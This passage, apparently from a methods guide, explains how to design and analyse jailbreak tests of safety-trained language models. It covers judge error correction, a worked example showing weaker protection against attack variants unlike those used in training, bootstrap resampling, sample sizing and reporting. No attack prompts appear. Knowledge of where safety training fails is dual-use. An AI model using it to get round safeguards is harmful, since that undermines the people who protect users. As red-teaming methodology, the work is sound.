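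When each goal is attempted more than once, the interval must also account for how similar the responses on the same goal are. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a method that could be adapted for this. Researchers used a language model to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, they resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's TPR and FPR from the range consistent with the labels, and applied the Rogan–Gladen formula. A jailbreak tester would resample whole goals instead and draw separate error rates for each cell.

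Human labels have errors too. Nine reviewers for the MLCommons benchmark labelled the same 40 responses and agreed well on whether each was a violation, with a reliability of 0.88. A single reviewer then labelled each of the remaining 819. If reviewers know which model or variant produced a response, their expectations can create the same false difference as a biased judge, so the tester should hide both from them.

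## Planning and analysing a test: a worked example

Saturation, unequal sampling and judge errors are easier to prevent than to correct, so a tester should settle the design and the analysis before making the first attempt. In the invented example below, a developer has trained a model on examples of one attack variant, and the tester wants to know whether the training works better against that matched variant than against a mismatched one.

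### The plan

- The tester puts the same 200 goals to the undefended and the defended model.
- Each model receives 50 attempts per goal with each variant, and the tester makes all 50 even if an early one succeeds. This gives 10,000 attempts for each combination of variant and model, or 40,000 in total.
- Before the first attempt, the tester writes down the two variants, the main measure (success per attempt) and the null hypothesis (equal efficacy against both variants).
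- People label a random sample of responses from each combination, without knowing which model or variant produced them.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes software that reports no statistics unless it is given at least 15 human labels. This test needs far more, because if 1.2% of attempts succeed, a random sample of 15 responses will contain no successes 83% of the time.

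The plan should also specify how to score responses that the judge doesn't rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the main judge refused to rate 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly responses to a strong attack that had usually succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered that attack's measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points. In a sieve analysis, this error would differ between variants and between models.

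Both models should run at the temperature users will encounter. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the behaviour under test, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the variance between questions.

### The results

After correction for judge errors, the results are:

| | Undefended | Defended | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
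| Matched: successes in 10,000 attempts | 1,200 (12%) | 120 (1.2%) | 90% |
| Mismatched: successes in 10,000 attempts | 600 (6%) | 480 (4.8%) | 20% |
| Matched: goals with at least one success | 148 | 25 | 83% |
| Mismatched: goals with at least one success | 97 | 82 | 15% |

Training leaves 10% of the original risk from the matched variant and 80% of the risk from the mismatched one, so the ratio of the two relative risks is 8. If all 40,000 attempts were independent, the standard error of its logarithm would be:

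√(0.88/1,200 + 0.988/120 + 0.94/600 + 0.952/480) = 0.11

The 95% confidence interval would then run from 6.4 to 10. But attempts on the same goal resemble one another. The goal counts in the table are what a beta-binomial model predicts for a within-goal correlation (ρ) of 0.2. In those counts, all 120 matched successes against the defended model come from just 25 goals, so a different list of goals could easily have given a very different estimate.

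With 50 attempts per goal and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. This multiplies the standard error by √10.8, to about 0.37, and widens the interval to 3.9–16. An adjustment this large is not unusual. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

The wider interval still does not account for the pairing of goals, which cancels part of the variation in difficulty. If a goal's success rates in any two of the four combinations had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.30 and the interval 4.4 to 14. If, for each variant, training cut every goal's success rate by the same proportion, the standard error would return to about 0.11.

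The evidence for a sieve effect is therefore strong, but the evidence that training protected against the mismatched variant at all is weak. With the same correlation of 0.5, the interval for efficacy is 83% to 94% against the matched variant and −6% to 40% against the mismatched one.

### Resampling whole goals

The tester doesn't have to guess these correlations. A bootstrap that resamples whole goals accounts for both the repeated attempts and the pairing. It starts from a table with one row per goal, such as these three:

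| Successes out of 50 | Matched, undefended | Matched, defended | Mismatched, undefended | Mismatched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | 31 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| Goal 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Draw 200 rows at random from the 200 goals, putting each row back after drawing it. Some goals will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Add up each of the four columns, then calculate the two efficacies and the ratio of the relative risks.
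3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the ratios. The values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

If the interval excludes 1, the tester rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level. Each row stays whole, so a resample that includes goal 1 twice includes its results for both variants and both models twice. Drawing the four columns separately would lose the benefit of pairing, and drawing single attempts would again make the interval too narrow. The tester can also resample the human labels in each round to include uncertainty about the judge.

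Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, but allows it for more complicated estimators. A direct formula is also available here and makes a useful check. For each goal, divide each of the four counts by the average of its column, then combine them:

d = mismatched defended − mismatched undefended − matched defended + matched undefended

The standard error of the log ratio is approximately the standard deviation of d divided by √200. The column averages, in the order they appear in the formula, are 2.4, 3, 0.6 and 6, so d is about −5.1 for goal 1 and zero for goal 3. Listing the goals with the largest values of d shows whether the result depends on only a few goals.

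The bootstrap is unreliable when successes are very rare. If only three goals had any matched successes on the defended model, about 5% of the resamples would include none of them and give an infinite ratio. If no goal had any, every resample would give an efficacy of exactly 100%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that such a zero-width interval is not evidence of zero uncertainty. Even if attacks succeeded on none of 200 randomly chosen goals, the true share of similar goals on which they would succeed could be as high as about 1.5%.

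### Two regression alternatives

A mixed model with a random effect for each goal handles unequal numbers of attempts well and can estimate how much efficacy varies from goal to goal. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend such models for AI benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. According to *New Report*, a summary of their work by NIST, the US standards agency, mixed models gave narrower intervals than simpler methods on data from 22 language models. Mixed models require more assumptions, but the analyst can check some of them.

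The usual version is a logistic model, which compares odds, so the analyst has to convert its results into success rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory tasks, used its fitted model to simulate each participant's success and calculated risk ratios from the simulations. A jailbreak analyst would predict each goal's success rate for both variants on both models, average over goals, and calculate efficacy from the averages.

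Generalised estimating equations fit the four average success rates directly, without assuming how difficulty is distributed. In this test they would also give a ratio of 8. Their standard errors come from the variation between goals and tend to be too small when there are few goals. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test at the 5% level gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. This test has 200 clusters, one per goal, but only 25 contribute to its smallest count, so a borderline result would call for caution.

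The goal-level bootstrap is the best default for a balanced test like this one. A mixed model becomes more attractive when the numbers of attempts differ or there are many variants.

### More goals or more attempts

For planning, it helps to separate the uncertainty that more attempts can reduce from the uncertainty that they can't. Ignoring pairing, the standard error of the log ratio with G goals and m attempts per goal for each combination is √(V ÷ G), where:

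V = (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ m) × Σ (1 − p) ÷ p

The sum runs over the four success rates. More attempts shrink only the part with m in it, while more goals shrink everything. With the success rates in this test and ρ = 0.2:

| Goals | Attempts per goal and combination | Total attempts | Standard error | 95% interval for a ratio of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 800 | 0.79 | 1.7 to 38 |
| 200 | 10 | 8,000 | 0.42 | 3.5 to 18 |
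| 200 | 50 | 40,000 | 0.37 | 3.9 to 16 |
| 200 | 500 | 400,000 | 0.36 | 4.0 to 16 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 40,000 | 0.19 | 5.5 to 12 |

The interval in the top row is very rough because the tester would expect only two or three matched successes on the defended model. Increasing the attempts from one to ten makes a large difference, but increasing them from ten to 500 makes very little. Spreading the planned 40,000 attempts over 1,000 goals would halve the standard error.

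Research on other benchmarks fits this pattern. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, chance variation in their responses usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Averaging a few responses per question can then reduce the noise a lot. In a 198-question example from Miller, using ten responses per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, even unlimited responses would lower it only to 6.6. Wang's data come from tests of correct answers, but jailbreak goals may differ more in difficulty than those questions do.

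If new goals took no effort to prepare, one attempt per goal would be the most efficient choice, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows for a similar problem. But someone has to write each goal and check that it is harmful. If preparing a goal uses as much of the budget as c attempts, the best number of attempts for each of the four combinations is √(c(1 − ρ) ÷ 4ρ), which equals √c when ρ = 0.2. That gives ten attempts if preparing a goal uses as much as 100 attempts, and the plan's 50 would be best only if it used as much as 2,500. A tester may still want 50 to report success after many attempts, or to tell leaky protection from all-or-nothing protection.

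Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. Adapted to a ratio R, with 80% power at the 5% level, it becomes:

Goals needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ (ln R)²

Suppose the tester wants to detect a ratio of 2, with efficacies of 60% and 20% and the same undefended success rates. The test needs about 220 goals with 50 attempts per combination (about 44,000 attempts in total), 290 goals with ten (11,500), or 1,020 goals with one (4,100). Pairing would usually lower these numbers, but the tester doesn't know ρ or the strength of the pairing in advance. A pilot test on a few dozen goals can give rough estimates of both.

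Some methods save attempts by concentrating them on the most informative goals. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes sampling every question a few times and then dividing the remaining attempts in proportion to how much each question's results varied. This works poorly when successes are rare. After ten attempts with the matched variant, about 94% of the goals on the defended model would have no success, so their estimated variation would be zero and they would receive no more attempts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tried another adaptive method on JailbreakBench, which had sampled only 26% of the prompts by the time the number of responses equalled the number of prompts. Giving every goal the same number of attempts is less efficient, but it keeps the two models comparable.

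### Testing many variants

With ten variants, the tester could keep the total at 40,000 attempts by making ten per goal with each variant on each model. The standard error for comparing two variants would rise only from 0.37 to 0.42. False positives are a larger problem, because ten variants form 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests have a 90% chance of producing at least one.

The safest approach is to plan a single main test, such as average efficacy against the matched variants compared with average efficacy against the mismatched ones. Any further comparisons need a correction. Two common ones start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

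- Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5, and so on. It then accepts every result up to the last one that passes.

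Suppose the five p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Four are significant without correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg and two with Holm. Holm suits a claim that the defence fails against one particular variant, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for variants that deserve further testing.

The correction must cover every comparison the tester made, including those left out of the report. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, applied Holm's method to all 36 comparisons between nine language models on a public benchmark and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant. Repeating an experiment and reporting only the best p-value also inflates the false-positive rate. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran each attack three times and tested the pooled results once, because choosing the smallest of three p-values would have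 roughly tripled that rate.

A correction for multiple tests doesn't improve the estimates themselves, and the variant with the most extreme efficacy in a noisy test probably owes some of it to luck. Partial pooling deals with this by moving each estimate towards the average of all the variants. The variant's own estimate, on the log scale, gets the weight:

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + SE²)

τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between variants, and SE is the standard error of the variant's estimate. Suppose the average efficacy is 50%, τ is 0.5 and one variant has an estimated efficacy of 80%. The pooled estimate for that variant is 68% if its SE is 0.5 and 79% if its SE is 0.1. The biology trial pooled its five tasks this way, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompt templates when each has only a few trials.

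Pooling the estimates for all variants towards one average would bring the matched and mismatched estimates closer together and understate the sieve effect, so each class needs its own average. Pooling can also hide a real weakness to a single unusual variant, so the tester should publish the unpooled estimates too and retest any variant that looks dangerous.

### Incomplete logs and adaptive attackers

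With only the successful prompts, the tester could calculate the case-only ratio, (480 ÷ 120) ÷ (600 ÷ 1,200), or 8, but not the two efficacies. If attackers had responded to the defence by using the mismatched variant twice as often, the ratio would have been 16. An analyst who has a log of only successful prompts should report the ratio together with the change in attack mix that could produce it without any difference in efficacy.

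An attack that adapts to refusals has to be counted as a whole. *Cortex* treats it as one trial with a fixed budget, however many messages it contains. The tester would then have 200 trials for each combination instead of 10,000. If the successes numbered 148, 25, 97 and 82, in the order of the results table, the ratio would be 5.0, with an interval from 3.2 to 7.7 before any gain in precision from pairing.

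Adaptive attacks also need several complete runs, and two may be too few. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports that, on one model, the first two runs had an agreement of 0.50 (where 1 is perfect) on which goals the attack achieved. A third run lowered the average agreement to 0.30 and overturned a conclusion that the first two had seemed to support.

### What the result supports

The test supports the claim that, on these 200 goals, training lowered the success rate per attempt by an estimated 90% for one matched variant and 20% for one mismatched variant. The claim is specific to the two models, the judge and the number of attempts used in the test.

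The right interval depends on whether the claim extends to other goals. NIST distinguishes performance on the questions in a benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the claim covers only these 200 goals, the interval needs to account only for chance in the responses, and for the ratio it is about 6.6 to 9.7. A claim about similar goals requires the wider interval from the goal-level bootstrap. That interval assumes that the 200 goals resemble a random sample of the wider population, which is doubtful for a hand-picked list.

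Neither interval applies to familiar and unfamiliar attacks in general, because the test has only one variant of each kind. For the same reason, the test can't estimate how much variants within a class differ, so the tester would have to assume a value. If the true log relative risks within each class had a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval for the ratio between the classes' typical relative risks would run from 0.8 to 82. Ten variants in each class would narrow it to between about 2.9 and 22, even if the uncertainty from the goals stayed the same.

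More goals would not solve this problem. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found a similar limit in rankings of AI agents, which depend partly on the software that connects a model to its tools. Most benchmarks included only two or three such programs. Even adding infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1. The budget for a jailbreak test should likewise go to whatever limits the claim, which may be the number of goals, variants or training runs.

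### A reporting checklist

Nguyen and colleagues propose a minimum record for jailbreak experiments. Adapted to a sieve analysis, it would include:

- the versions and settings of both models, the attack examples used in safety training, and the number of training runs
- the full list of goals and how the tester chose them
- every variant tested, whether it was matched or mismatched, and when the tester decided this
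- the number of attempts for each goal, variant and model, the stopping rule, and any failed calls or retries
- results for the plain requests, with the same number of attempts as the attacks
- the judge's version, instructions and threshold, the treatment of missing verdicts, and the human labels for each variant and model
- success per attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts, for every variant and not only the strongest
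- efficacy against each variant and the ratio between variants, with confidence intervals and the unit of resampling
- every comparison made, the correction for multiple tests, and any departure from the plan
- the counts for each goal, so that other researchers can repeat the bootstrap
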